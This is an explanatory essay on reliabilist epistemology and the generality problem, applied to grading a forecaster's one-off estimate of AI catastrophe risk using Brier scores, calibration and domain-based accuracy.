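# Reliabilism, the generality problem and the grading of forecasts by their method

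## Judging a forecast by the process that produced it

Reliabilism is a family of theories in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Reliabilists hold that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Frank Ramsey sketched a similar theory of knowledge in a note published in 1931, after his death, but the standard version, which concerns justification, comes from a 1979 paper by the American philosopher Alvin Goldman. Philosophers developed reliabilism for everyday beliefs, such as the belief that there is a tree outside the window, but it is also relevant to forecasts, especially those that nobody can yet check.

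Ana, an invented forecaster, says in 2026 that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning that AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. She extends the recent trend in what AI systems can do and estimates a 0.8 chance that some system will outperform people at nearly all work before 2100. If that happens, she estimates a 0.5 chance that people will lose control of such a system, a figure she settles on after reading the arguments on both sides and asking herself what seems right. If they do lose control, she estimates a 0.25 chance of a catastrophe. She multiplies these to get 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10. Finally, she considers that no earlier technology has wiped out humanity, but leaves her figure unchanged because no earlier technology could act on its own.

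A reader judging this forecast has no outcome to score it against, only Ana's account of how she reached it.

### One outcome and a probability of 10%

Even if the reader could wait until 2100, the outcome would not show whether Ana was right. She gave a 90% chance to there being no catastrophe, but forecasters who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or 40% also considered that the more likely outcome. A catastrophe would not prove her wrong either, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

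The outcome would still provide some evidence. Seventy-four years without a catastrophe would favour the 1% forecast over Ana's 10%, but only by 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. A catastrophe would favour Ana's forecast by ten to one, though there might be no survivors to use that evidence.

Weather forecasters avoid this difficulty because they forecast every day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) borrows an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a forecaster announces in the morning that the probability of rain is 0.8. Whether or not it rains, people learn little about the forecaster from that one day, so they must evaluate him by his performance over a longer period. They can't do the same for Ana's question, because whether the catastrophe happens by 2100 will be settled only once.

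It is hard to derive probabilities for events of this kind from data. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, uses the example of heart attacks among men with diabetes. A researcher can observe a population of such men for ten years and count the heart attacks, but the count gives a rate for the population, not a probability for one particular man. In practice, people estimate the probability of a new event from a set of past events, called a reference class, and the estimate can vary widely with the class they use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, repeat a story about Alfred, a Canadian former boy scout at a rodeo where most of the crowd got in without paying. The share who failed to pay is 99% among everyone present, 10% among the former scouts and 33% among the Canadians. Data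 about the crowd cannot show which of these is the probability that Alfred failed to pay, because nobody else at the rodeo is both a Canadian and a former scout. The problem is not limited to frequentists, who identify probabilities with rates in populations. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability face versions of it as well.

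Another reason to look past the outcome is that people can be right by luck, and this would apply even if Ana had made a flat yes-or-no prediction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* points out that someone who believes the sky is blue because a horoscope told him so has a true belief but no justification for it. Similarly, a forecaster who picks numbers from a hat will sometimes do better on a given question than one who studied it for a year. People would want to see the hat tried many times before concluding that it was the better method.

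### Scoring many forecasts

Statisticians have worked out how to run such a trial, and several of their terms matter here. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Ana's credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 0.1, and her probability forecast is her statement of that credence.

The most widely used score for probability forecasts comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. A forecast of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not.

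Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under many of the schemes then in use, he complained, a forecaster could do better by studying the scoring system than by studying the weather. His own score removes the temptation, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose Ana's credence really is 0.1. By her own lights, if she reports 0.1 she should expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she shades her report down to 0, she should expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, and if she inflates it to 0.2 the expected score is again 0.10. In general, a forecaster with credence *q* who reports *p* should expect

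*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²,

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A score with this feature is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the credence actually held. (If no other report does equally well, as here, the rule is strictly proper.) The property is easy to lose. Leave out the squaring, so that the score is just the distance between forecast and outcome, and Ana should expect 0.18 from an honest 0.1 but only 0.10 from a report of 0. She would do best to say that there is no risk at all, which she does not believe.

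Papers in this literature differ on whether a higher score is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat a score as a reward, so higher is better. In most recent work, lower is better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster gives 200 different events a 10% chance and about 20 of them happen, she is well calibrated at 10%. But a good forecaster needs more than calibration. Brier described ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, over a stretch when it rained three times. A forecaster who had said 0.3 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts would not have helped anyone tell when it would rain. In the modern form of Brier's score, where lower is better, he would have earned 0.21. The actual forecaster,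 who varied the numbers, earned about 0.095. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large.) The constant forecaster lacks sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's word for how concentrated the forecasts are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the events.

These methods all rely on averages. Ana's one forecast scores 0.01 if there is no catastrophe and 0.81 if there is. If there is none, a man who said 0% because he dislikes thinking about the subject scores a perfect 0 and beats her. Comparing her scores on other questions with somebody else's would not be enough either. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they come from the same set of situations, because some things are harder to predict than others, and a forecaster who sticks to easy questions will look good.

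So to grade Ana's forecast, a reader needs to place it in a larger set of cases. The natural candidate is the set of cases in which people reasoned as she did. Goldman took the same approach to belief in general.

### Goldman's proposal

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) set out to explain what makes a belief justified without using terms such as "evidence", "reason" or "justified", since those are the terms that need explaining. He allowed the explanation to use belief, truth, causation and statistical frequency.

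Goldman began with theories of justification that leave out why a person holds a belief, and he found counterexamples to each. In one, Humperdink studies logic with Elmer Fraud, who teaches that any "either-or" statement with at least 40 parts is very probably true. The rule is nonsense, and Humperdink has no reason to trust it. He then comes across a statement with 40 parts, the seventh of which is "I exist", and believes it because it has 40 parts. His belief cannot be false, since nobody can believe anything without existing, but he has not noticed that, and his belief is plainly unjustified. Goldman concluded that the fault lies in what caused the belief, so a theory of justification has to be about causes.

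Goldman classed confused reasoning, wishful thinking, reliance on emotional attachment, mere hunch or guesswork, and hasty generalization as faulty ways of forming beliefs. He classed standard perceptual processes, remembering, good reasoning and introspection as sound. The faulty processes tend to produce error a large proportion of the time, while the sound ones produce beliefs that are generally true. He therefore proposed that how justified a belief is depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Reliability is, to a first approximation, the tendency of a process to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.

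Goldman had banned words like "good" from his theory, but "good reasoning" can appear on the sound list because the lists are the data from which he draws the theory. His data also included differences in how justified beliefs are. If Jones thinks he has seen a mountain goat, he is better justified if he had a good look at it from 30 yards than if he caught a glimpse from far away. Beliefs from distant glimpses are also wrong more often, so justification and reliability rise and fall together. Goldman did not say how reliable a process must be before its beliefs count as justified, because he thought the ordinary idea of justification is vague on the point. The process need not be perfectly reliable, so a justified belief can be false.

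Reasoning needs separate treatment because even flawless reasoning can lead to error when its premises are false. Goldman required only that it be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly yields true conclusions when its inputs are true. The inputs must then be justified separately. Ana is right to multiply her three probabilities, but the product can be no better than the 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 that went into it, and she got the 0.5 by asking herself what seemed right. If that amounts to a hunch, it is on Goldman's list of faulty processes, and the 10% forecast is faulty for the same reason.

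Goldman wrote about beliefs that are true or false, but a credence of 0.1 is neither. Later reliabilists have therefore measured a process's reliability by scoring all the credences it produces, with the Brier score or a measure of calibration.

The same paper also distinguishes process tokens from process types. A process token is the particular course of reasoning that produced one belief or forecast, such as Ana's thinking before she announced her 10%. A process type is a repeatable kind of reasoning to which a token belongs, such as extrapolating a trend. If people extrapolate trends 100 times and get 80 right, the type has a success rate of 80%. A token happens only once and has no such rate, so Goldman took reliability to be a property of types.

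### A sign of good reasoning or its ground

Nearly everyone in epistemology accepts that justified beliefs are more likely to be true than unjustified ones, so accepting this is not enough to agree with Goldman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* calls this a central idea about justification in general, and adds that reliabilists put it at the front of their account. They treat reliability as the ground of justification, not just a sign of it. A fever is a good sign of infection, but being infected doesn't consist in having a fever. A fair coin's tendency to land heads half the time, by contrast, is what its fairness consists in.

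Goldman held that reliability is what makes a belief justified, rather than just a sign that it is. He said at the outset that he wanted to find the underlying source of justification, as well as correct conditions for it. Someone who thinks reliability is only a sign can accept both of his lists and all his observations about mountain goats, and still say that the source lies elsewhere. Evidentialists, for instance, hold that a belief is justified when it fits the evidence the believer has.

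Telling the two claims apart requires a case in which the sign and the supposed source separate, and Goldman supplied one himself. Imagine a world where a benevolent demon arranges things so that wishes usually come true. Wishful thinking is reliable there, so if reliability is the ground of justification, the wishful thinkers seem to be justified, which many people find hard to accept. Goldman considered accepting the result, counting only a process's success in surroundings that nobody has manipulated, or judging the demon's world by what is reliable in ours. But the demon might be about to start work in our world too, so he also suggested that people call beliefs justified when they *believe* the process behind them to be reliable. He admitted to being unsure which reply was best. The last one looks like a retreat, because it explains why people use the word "justified" as they do, and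 someone who regards reliability as a mere sign of justification could accept that explanation without giving anything up.

Even without a demon, it matters for Ana whether reliability is the ground of justification or only a sign of it. Suppose that people who reason as she does have an excellent record on questions with known answers, but a careful critic finds no good argument for her 0.5. If reliability is only a sign, the record is a reason to suspect that the critic has missed something, but the critic could still be right and the forecast still bad. If reliability is the ground, and the record is a fair guide to it, then the forecast is justified, and the missing argument matters only so far as it shows that she was reasoning in some other, less reliable way. Either way, the reader grades the forecast after Ana has made it. Goldman's theory suits this task because, as he stresses in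 *The Internalist Conception of Justification*, it is a test for beliefs that somebody already holds, not a rule for choosing them.

On a view like Goldman's, Ana's grade depends on the record of the type of process she used, so the reader must know which type that is before looking up the record. Goldman called the breadth or narrowness of process types a critical problem for his analysis, and said that he could not yet give a precise account of how people choose among them.

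## The reliabilist view that a good process is one that tends to be accurate

Goldman did not settle how to choose the process type, but other philosophers have extended his main idea to probabilities. In *What is justified credence?*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aafira and Halim, who are both 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she has noticed that about 90% of the days that follow days like today have been sunny. Halim is confident because he likes sunshine. They will get the same score tomorrow, so if her credence is better than his, it must be because of how she reached it. Reliabilists can explain the difference. If Aafira keeps forecasting this way, about 90% of the days to which she gives a 90% chance of sun will be sunny, while Halim will keep saying 90% even during long stretches of rain.

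A rival answer is that good credences are coherent ones. Bayesians require that a person's credences obey the laws of probability and that she update them by conditionalization. This means that when she learns something, her new credence in a claim should equal her old credence in it given what she has learned. Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* uses a character called Ira to show that these rules exclude very little. Ira starts out certain that the moon is green cheese, and he becomes less confident that the next emerald will be green as he sees more green ones, yet he breaks no Bayesian rule. Forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and at 40% need not break one either, so a reader can't use coherence to decide which of them to trust.

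Some Bayesians add that people should start by spreading their credence evenly over the possibilities. Beddor objects that this would stop them learning from experience. Someone who starts neutral between worlds where the past is a guide to the future and worlds where it isn't will learn nothing about the next emerald from the earlier ones. A reliabilist can instead judge starting assumptions by how accurate they are in the person's world and in worlds like it, which makes ordinary assumptions good and Ira's bad. Nobody first has to prove by reasoning alone that the ordinary assumptions are accurate. Ana relies on an assumption of this kind when she extends a trend.

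Reliabilism also fits the reason people want forecasts, which is to know what will happen. It gives awkward verdicts on people who reason carefully but are systematically deceived. Still, it has enough in its favour to be worth working out how it applies to probabilities.

### Closeness to the truth or calibration

Goldman's success rate does not apply directly to credences, because they are neither true nor false. Measuring how often the corresponding claims come true does not help. In *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, Tang imagines a city where it rains on 90% of days and a process that gives rain a credence of 0.51 every day. If it happens to rain all month, every claim that it will rain is true, yet someone who knows how often it rains there should have been far more confident.

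Dunn, in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues that the average Brier score of a process's credences is the wrong measure too. If 90% of a process's claims are true, the best constant credence is 0.9, which scores 0.09 on average. If 60% are true, the best is 0.6, which scores 0.24. Both processes give the right number for their claims, yet by this measure the second is much less reliable. If justification depended on the average score, no middling credence could be highly justified. This would apply especially to Ana's 0.5 for losing control of AI, since a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

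Dunn's other argument compares ways of spotting birds:

- One process detects a blue patch in a tree and gives a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay. There is one 95% of the time, so the average score is 0.0475.
- A process for cardinals detects a red patch and gives a credence of 0.7. Berries are red too, and there is a cardinal only 70% of the time, so the average score is 0.21.
- A timid blue-jay process detects the same blue patch but gives a credence of only 0.6. Its average score is 0.17.

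The timid process scores better than the cardinal process, even though only the cardinal process gives the best credence it could, given what it detects. Dunn concludes that the score measures something other than reliability.

For yes-or-no beliefs, he explains, getting a lot of truth goes together with responding correctly to how often the claims are true. For credences the two come apart, and the Brier score adds them up. Suppose a process gives credence *b*ⱼ to *n*ⱼ of its *N* claims, and a share *r*ⱼ of those are true. Then

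Brier score = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*)(*r*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ)² + Σ (*n*ⱼ/*N*) *r*ⱼ(1 − *r*ⱼ).

The first sum is the calibration score, which is 0 when every stated credence matches the share of true claims. The second is the refinement score, which measures how mixed each group of claims is. It is 0 if the claims in each group are all true or all false, and 0.25 if every group is half and half. The timid process's 0.17 is 0.1225 for calibration plus 0.0475 for refinement. The cardinal process's 0.21 comes entirely from refinement.

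Dunn measures reliability by the calibration score alone, so on his view only the timid process is at fault. He takes the idea from Ramsey, who proposed praising or blaming a habit of thought according to how close the degree of belief it produces is to the proportion of cases in which it leads to truth.

Dunn also counts the credences that the process would have produced in nearby situations, because a process can have an accurate record by luck. He imagines a professor who lies to every other student who asks him a question. Jane has always happened to ask when he was telling the truth, so all her beliefs from him are true, but asking him is still not a reliable way to find things out. Dunn judges her process by varying accidental facts, such as when she visited, while holding fixed the laws of nature and other non-accidental patterns.

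### Two perfectly calibrated processes

Suppose that 100 events might happen and 20 of them do. One process says 20% every time. Another says 90% for 20 of the events, of which 18 happen, and 2.5% for the other 80, of which 2 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, so if these figures are no accident, Dunn's measure rates them as equally reliable. Their Brier scores are far apart, though:

- always 20%: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
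- 90% or 2.5%: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.0375

The two processes differ only in refinement. The second distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, while the first, like Brier's constant rain forecaster, does not help anyone decide which events to prepare for.

Dunn accepts this, but he denies that the more useful process is more reliable. In his example, one doctor gives a 0.7 chance of a broken finger to every patient with a swollen one. Another doctor, who also asks about pain, can say 0.9 for some patients and 0.5 for others. Both may be perfectly calibrated, and Dunn treats the ability to separate the patients as a different virtue from reliability. After all, people can be as reliable when they say "broken or jammed" as when they say "broken", though they are less helpful.

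This may be right about the word "reliable", but it leaves a problem about justification. If a doctor knows that a patient is in severe pain and still says 0.7, something is wrong with that credence. Dunn allows that the doctor would be better justified if she also took the pain into account, because she would then be using more of the evidence. Tang makes the stronger claim that if a forecaster says 20% every morning because it rains on 20% of days, and ignores strong evidence that it is about to rain, her 20% is no longer justified, however well calibrated she is. A person can even guarantee perfect calibration in any world by giving 0.5 to every claim and to its negation, because exactly half of those claims are true.

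### Matching the probability given the grounds

Tang's remedy is to bring the evidence into the theory. He calls the experience, memory or belief from which a person forms a credence its ground. A credence of *x* in a claim is justified if the objective probability that the claim is true, given that the credence rests on that ground, is *x* or close to it, and the person has no fuller ground on which the probability is different. Someone who seems to see an elephant is not justified in being confident that there is one if she also remembers taking a drug that makes people hallucinate elephants.

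On this account, middling credences can be fully justified. If Jack tells the truth 60% of the time and there is no other evidence, 0.6 is the right credence in whatever he says. The rain forecaster who ignores her data does not have a justified credence, because she has a fuller ground that would support a different one.

Pettigrew argues that Tang's and Dunn's accounts, once repaired, agree in their verdicts. He uses an example to repair Tang's. Two people each have a credence of 0.5 that a die has landed on an even number, because the die is fair. The first has also heard that the number is below 4 and, separately, that it is above 1. The second has heard only that it is 2 or 3. Their total information is equivalent, and given all of it the probability of an even number is still a half. But "below 4" on its own is a fuller ground for the first person, and it makes the probability one third,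 so she fails Tang's extra condition while the second person meets it. Pettigrew therefore asks separately whether the credence matches the probability given the ground the person actually used and whether it matches the probability given all the information she has. On each question, the two people get the same verdict.

Dunn's account needs a different fix because it does not specify which process produced a given credence. Pettigrew borrows a suggestion from the philosopher Juan Comesaña and includes the ground in the description of the process, as in "forming credence *x* in this claim on this ground". This process always produces the same credence, and it is calibrated if the claim is true in a share *x* of the nearby situations in which the person has that ground. Pettigrew says this share is something like what Tang means by the objective probability given the ground, so the same credences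 count as justified on both accounts.

Neither account explains why anyone should want a credence to match that probability. Pettigrew's own explanation returns to accuracy. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the credence that equals the objective probability on a given ground has the best expected score. Using the Brier score this way avoids Dunn's objection, because it compares different credences on the same ground. Given a blue patch, 0.95 has a better expected score than 0.6. Given a red patch, 0.7 has the best expected score, so the cardinal process is no longer penalized for red patches being less informative than blue ones.

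### The probability of a one-off event

By this standard, Ana's 10% is justified if the objective probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is about 10% given her grounds, which are the trend in AI, the arguments about control and the record of earlier technologies. That probability is hard to determine.

Tang defines objective probability as hypothetical frequency, or how often such claims would be true if people formed such credences on such grounds many times over. For a coin tossed only once, imagining more tosses is enough. He avoids physical chance because, on some views, everything in a deterministic world has a chance of 0 or 1, which would make Ana's credence of 10% wrong however well she reasoned. He also avoids logical probability, the degree to which evidence is supposed to support a claim as a matter of logic, because he suspects that it may turn out to mean just the credence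 a person ought to have, which the theory was meant to explain.

Some events cannot be repeated, even in imagination, so Tang counts other claims instead. Suppose Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives this a credence of 0.9. The relevant claims may be all those this teacher makes about Darwin to which Ida gives a credence of 0.9. If about 90% of them are true, her credence may well be justified.

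For Ana, the other claims would be those to which she gives 10% on similar grounds. They might be forecasts about AI, forecasts about any new technology, or anything she works out by multiplying three guesses. Tang recognises that the answer depends on the type of process, and does not claim to have a full solution. Pettigrew keeps the claim fixed and varies the situation, so he would ask how often AI causes a catastrophe in nearby situations where Ana has the same grounds. He calls the notion of objective probability a substantial problem and leaves it aside.

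Even if such a probability exists, nobody knows it, so Ana cannot use these accounts to decide which number to adopt. In *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics*, Clifton tries to make reliabilism usable. In his statistical reliabilism, a credence is justified only relative to a set of processes under comparison, a set of models of how the events come about, and a measure of reliability. One such measure is the average Brier score on cases with known outcomes.

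Clifton imagines two friends in a field who each state a credence that a flower is a corncockle and then check a guidebook. When they come to a new flower in dim light, they could adopt the credence of whichever friend has scored better overall, or better in dim light. The dim-light cases are more like the new one, but if there are only half as many of them, their scores are a less certain guide. So the ground that includes more of what they know is not always the better one to use. Ana faces an extreme version of this choice, because no past case shares all her grounds and she can find comparable cases only by setting aside some of what she knows.

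### Average accuracy over a domain

Beddor combines these choices into the choice of a domain *D*, a finite set of possible worlds relevantly similar to the person's own. The reliability score of a credence is its average accuracy over *D*. He measures accuracy as 1 minus the credence's squared distance from the truth, so higher scores are better.

In his example, *D* contains only a rainy world and a sunny one. A credence of 0.9 in rain has an accuracy of 0.99 in the rainy world and 0.19 in the sunny one, an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 has accuracies of 0.36 and 0.96, an average of 0.66, so it is more reliable. The most reliable credence is 0.5, which has an accuracy of 0.75 in both worlds.

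In general, the best credence in a claim equals the share of *D* in which the claim is true. If that share is *s*, a credence of *c* has an average accuracy of

1 − *s*(1 − *s*) − (*c* − *s*)²,

which is highest when *c* equals *s*. The algebra is the same as in the argument that the Brier score is proper, with the share *s* in place of the forecaster's own credence. This substitution is what makes the account reliabilist, since *s* depends on the worlds in *D* and the forecaster may have no idea what it is. Beddor proves the result for every strictly proper scoring rule. He does not require perfection, and suggests that a credence is reliable enough if it scores as well as the person is able to.

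This test suits only the credences that people hold before they have any evidence. Suppose that half the worlds in *D* are rainy and that someone looks out of the window. It is raining in 90% of the worlds where it looks rainy, and dry in 90% of the worlds where it doesn't. If it looks rainy, she should raise her credence in rain from 0.5 to 0.9, but over the whole of *D*, 0.9 is less accurate on average than 0.5. Beddor therefore scores the whole policy of updating. If she moves to 0.9 when it looks rainy and to 0.1 when it doesn't, her average accuracy is 0.91, against 0.75 if she ignores the window and stays at 0.5.

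A policy of always being right would score 1, but nobody can follow it. Beddor considers only policies that give the same response whenever the evidence is the same. The best of them sets the credence in a claim to the share of worlds with that evidence in which the claim is true. A person whose starting credences were ideal would get exactly this by conditionalization. (The proof assumes that what she learns is true and that she can tell what she has learned.)

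Beddor applies this result to two old problems for reliabilism. One concerns evidence that should undermine a belief. Art sees a blue sculpture, and the curator tells him that it is white but lit with blue light. She has confused it with another piece, but Art has no way of knowing that, and he ignores her. His eyesight is reliable, so a simple reliabilist must call his belief justified. The other problem is bootstrapping. Roxanne has never checked her fuel gauge. Each day she reads "full", concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right again. After a week she decides that the gauge is reliable. Each step seems reliable, but she has tested the gauge only against itself. Beddor argues that neither Art nor Roxanne conditionalizes. Art should have become less confident after the curator's warning, and Roxanne should be no more confident in the gauge than her readings alone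 would make her.

### Ana's ideal credence

All this works once there is a domain, but Ana's ideal credence depends on which worlds go into it. Take 1,000 invented worlds in which she has exactly the evidence that she has in 2026. They differ in how hard it is for people to keep control of advanced AI, which her evidence does not settle. In 900 of them it is easy, and there is no catastrophe. In the other 100 it is hard, and AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 in 30 of those. If *D* contains all 1,000 worlds, the best credence is 30/1,000, or 3%. If *D* contains only the 100 worlds where control is hard, it is 30/100, or 30%. The average accuracy of three possible forecasts is:

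| Credence | *D* = all 1,000 worlds | *D* = the 100 worlds where control is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.971 | 0.717 |
| 10% | 0.966 | 0.750 |
| 30% | 0.898 | 0.790 |

Ana's 10% is not the best credence in either column. Updating on her evidence won't settle the matter, because she has the same evidence in all 1,000 worlds.

Beddor mentions that *D* could contain either the worlds nearest to the person's own or the worlds where conditions are normal for forming beliefs. Someone who prefers the nearest worlds might think that the difficulty of controlling AI is not a matter of chance and should be the same throughout *D*. Ana's ideal credence would then be 30% if control is in fact hard and 0% if it is easy. Someone who prefers normal conditions could keep all 1,000 worlds, since Ana's judgement might work normally in any of them, and her ideal credence would be 3%. Beddor also allows *D*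 to have no sharp boundary, with some worlds counting for more than others. If the 100 worlds where control is hard carried a third of the total weight, Ana's 10% would be ideal.

She might try to avoid the choice by giving a range, say 3% to 30%. But Tang found in a later paper, *Reliabilism and Imprecise Credences*, that it is difficult to say when a range is reliable. If a process counts as calibrated whenever the share of true claims falls inside the range it gives, a forecaster who always says "0% to 100%" is perfectly calibrated.

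Beddor deliberately leaves the choice of *D* open. He does not need to pick a domain, because his theorems hold for every finite one, but this also means that they give no reason to prefer one to another. The choice matters little to his verdict on Ira, because the moon isn't green cheese in any world that could plausibly go into *D*, but it can change the ideal credence for Ana's forecast by a factor of ten.

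## Why one forecast belongs to many process types

To grade Ana's forecast, a reliabilist has to settle which worlds count and also choose a type of process, but Ana's reasoning belongs to indefinitely many types. The generality problem is to find a principled rule for picking the relevant type, the one whose reliability is supposed to determine whether the forecast is justified.

### The maple tree

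Two critics of reliabilism, Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, explain the problem with an ordinary belief. Smith has good eyesight and knows what the common trees look like. One sunny afternoon she looks out of a window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. Her belief is plainly justified, and a reliabilist will want to say that this is because she used a reliable process. But what happened was a process token, in which light reached her eyes, nerves fired and a belief followed. The types it belongs to include:

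- forming a belief by sight
- going from a retinal image with certain exact features to the belief that there is a maple nearby
- telling a tree's species from the shape of its leaves
- telling the species of a tree that is behind a solid obstruction

Sight in general is fairly reliable, and judging that a tree is a maple by its distinctive look is more reliable still. But Smith also identified a tree behind a solid object, the window, and people are usually bad at that because most solid objects are not transparent. Whether reliabilism counts her belief as justified therefore depends on how somebody describes what she did. Conee and Feldman complain that philosophers often miss this. These philosophers describe a process in one way and announce what reliabilism implies about it, but the theory implies nothing until it includes a way of choosing the description.

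### What a solution has to do

Conee and Feldman think that picking a sensible type for Smith by hand, though easy, does not solve the problem if it has to be done case by case. They compare it to the claim that a horse wins a race because it is "the suitable type" of horse. Someone who waits for each race to finish and then points to some feature of the winner has not explained why horses win. Their first condition is therefore that a solution must be principled. The rule can be vague and can vary with context, but it must pick out a type whenever there is a definite fact about whether a belief is justified.

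Second, the rule's verdicts must be defensible. A rule that sorted beliefs by the day of the week on which people formed them would be general, but the reliability of its types would have nothing to do with justification.

The third requirement is that the rule must be true to the spirit of reliabilism, which means that the reliability of the process must determine the verdict. Suppose the only relevant types are "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence". This proposal is principled, and its verdicts may well be right, but anyone applying it must judge whether the evidence is adequate, and so judge the belief, before she can assign it a type. Evidentialists could accept every verdict, and the word "process" would add nothing. A reader who files Ana's forecast under "careful reasoning about AI" makes the same mistake, because "careful" already gives the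 forecast the grade she was supposed to work out.

Conee and Feldman can test a proposed rule on Smith because everyone agrees that her belief is justified. They couldn't test it on Ana's forecast, because people disagree about whether forecasts like hers are any good. A rule would have to yield correct results in cases like Smith's before anyone had reason to trust its result for Ana.

### Too narrow and too broad

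Feldman had raised the problem earlier, in *Reliability and Justification* (1985), where he described two ways a rule for choosing types can fail. What he called the Single Case Problem arises when types are so narrow that some have only one member. Such a type has a perfect record if that member is a true belief and the worst possible record if it is false. If every type were like this, all true beliefs would be justified and all false ones unjustified. What he called the No-Distinction Problem arises when types are so broad that good and bad reasoning get the same grade. Every conclusion is inferred, so if the relevant type were "inferring", all conclusions would be equally justified.

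Both dangers apply to forecasts. If the relevant type contains only Ana's forecast, the type's score depends entirely on whether there is a catastrophe, so grading by method becomes grading by outcome. If the type is "forecasting", Ana gets the same grade as someone who picks numbers from a hat.

Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, thinks the Single Case Problem is easy to avoid. A thermometer that has never been used can be reliable, because its reliability depends on what it would do over a suitable range of cases. The same goes for a type of process with only one member. This removes the absurd result, but it helps little with Ana, because nobody knows how often AI would cause a catastrophe in situations where she had exactly these inputs.

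Reliability doesn't rise steadily as process types become narrower, so a reader can't simply choose the narrowest type that has a useful record. In *The Temporal Generality Problem*, Weatherson (2012) imagines reading in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, that Barack Obama is the president, and believing it. Believing what newspapers print is very reliable, but believing what *The Onion* prints is a narrower type and highly unreliable. Coming to believe that Obama is the president, however, was very reliable in 2012.

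### Everyday kinds of reasoning

Goldman's lists of good and bad processes used everyday categories such as remembering, guessing and hasty generalization. Conee and Feldman agree that these gave his theory much of its appeal, but they argue that such categories can't supply the rule. One process fits too many of them. Smith's process was visual, but it was also tree-identifying, daytime and indoor. The categories are also too broad. From a hasty glance, someone can be well justified in believing there is a tree in the yard but not at all justified in a belief about exactly how many leaves it has.

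A more promising idea is that the relevant type is the habit or strategy the person uses. An expert naturalist and a novice can look at the same tree from the same spot, and the expert is better justified because she has better habits. But Smith may be using several habits at once, such as concentrating, recalling which trees grow in the area and counting the points on leaves, or none, as when she happens to notice a cardinal on a branch. Even a single habit can produce beliefs of very different quality. If Jones always judges what a philosophy article is about from its last paragraph, he will be justified only when the author sums up clearly there.

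Extrapolating a trend, the process type used as an example so far, also covers both extending a line through fifty years of measurements and extending one through two points. Describing the type in more detail helps only up to a point. Conee and Feldman consider a much narrower type, using sight to identify the species of a close, unobstructed, opaque object in bright sunlight, and observe that it still includes identifications by people who are drunk, distraught or unfamiliar with the species.

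### The process actually at work

Alston looked to psychology for a rule. He argued that although Smith's process has endlessly many properties, there is a fact about which features of her experience led to her belief. She might have responded to the shape of the leaves, the texture of the bark or the outline of the whole tree. Alston uses "function" in its mathematical sense, here for a mapping from features of Smith's experience to beliefs. On his view, one such function was actually at work in her mind, and it determines the relevant type.

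This applies to inference too. Someone believes that John will come to the party if he is well, and that he is well, and concludes that he will come. She may be following a valid rule, or she may draw that conclusion from any beliefs about John. Both habits lead to the same conclusion here, but the second is much less reliable. Alston suggests finding out which she is using by giving her other premises and seeing what she concludes.

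The proposal has the advantage of excluding types such as "processes that happen on a Wednesday", because the day of the week did not lead Smith to her belief. It also explains why Jones is better justified when he sees a mountain goat from nearby than from far away, since the two experiences have different features and would activate different functions. Alston admits that a lot depends on his assumption about the mind, and says that reliabilists may as well give up if there is no fact about which function is at work.

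Conee and Feldman reply that there are too many such facts. Suppose that Smith did respond to the shape of the leaves. She is disposed to believe "maple" when she sees exactly that shape, to believe "maple" when she sees any of several similar shapes and, more broadly, to believe "maple", "oak" or "elm" depending on the shape. She exercises all three dispositions when she forms her belief. They compare this to a pot of water boiling at sea level. The event is a boiling of water at sea-level pressure, a boiling of water and a boiling of a liquid. All three descriptions are physically real, and physics gives no reason to single one out.

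Alston's partial answer is that the relevant function must end in the belief the person actually formed. He also generally takes the functions behind perceptual beliefs to be as specific as possible, so any difference in the input that affects the process makes it a different function. This picks out one type for each token, but the type will then normally produce only one belief. If that belief cannot be false, the type is perfectly reliable however silly the reasoning. Goldman's Humperdink, who believed a disjunction because it had 40 parts, would be justified, since one of the parts was "I exist".

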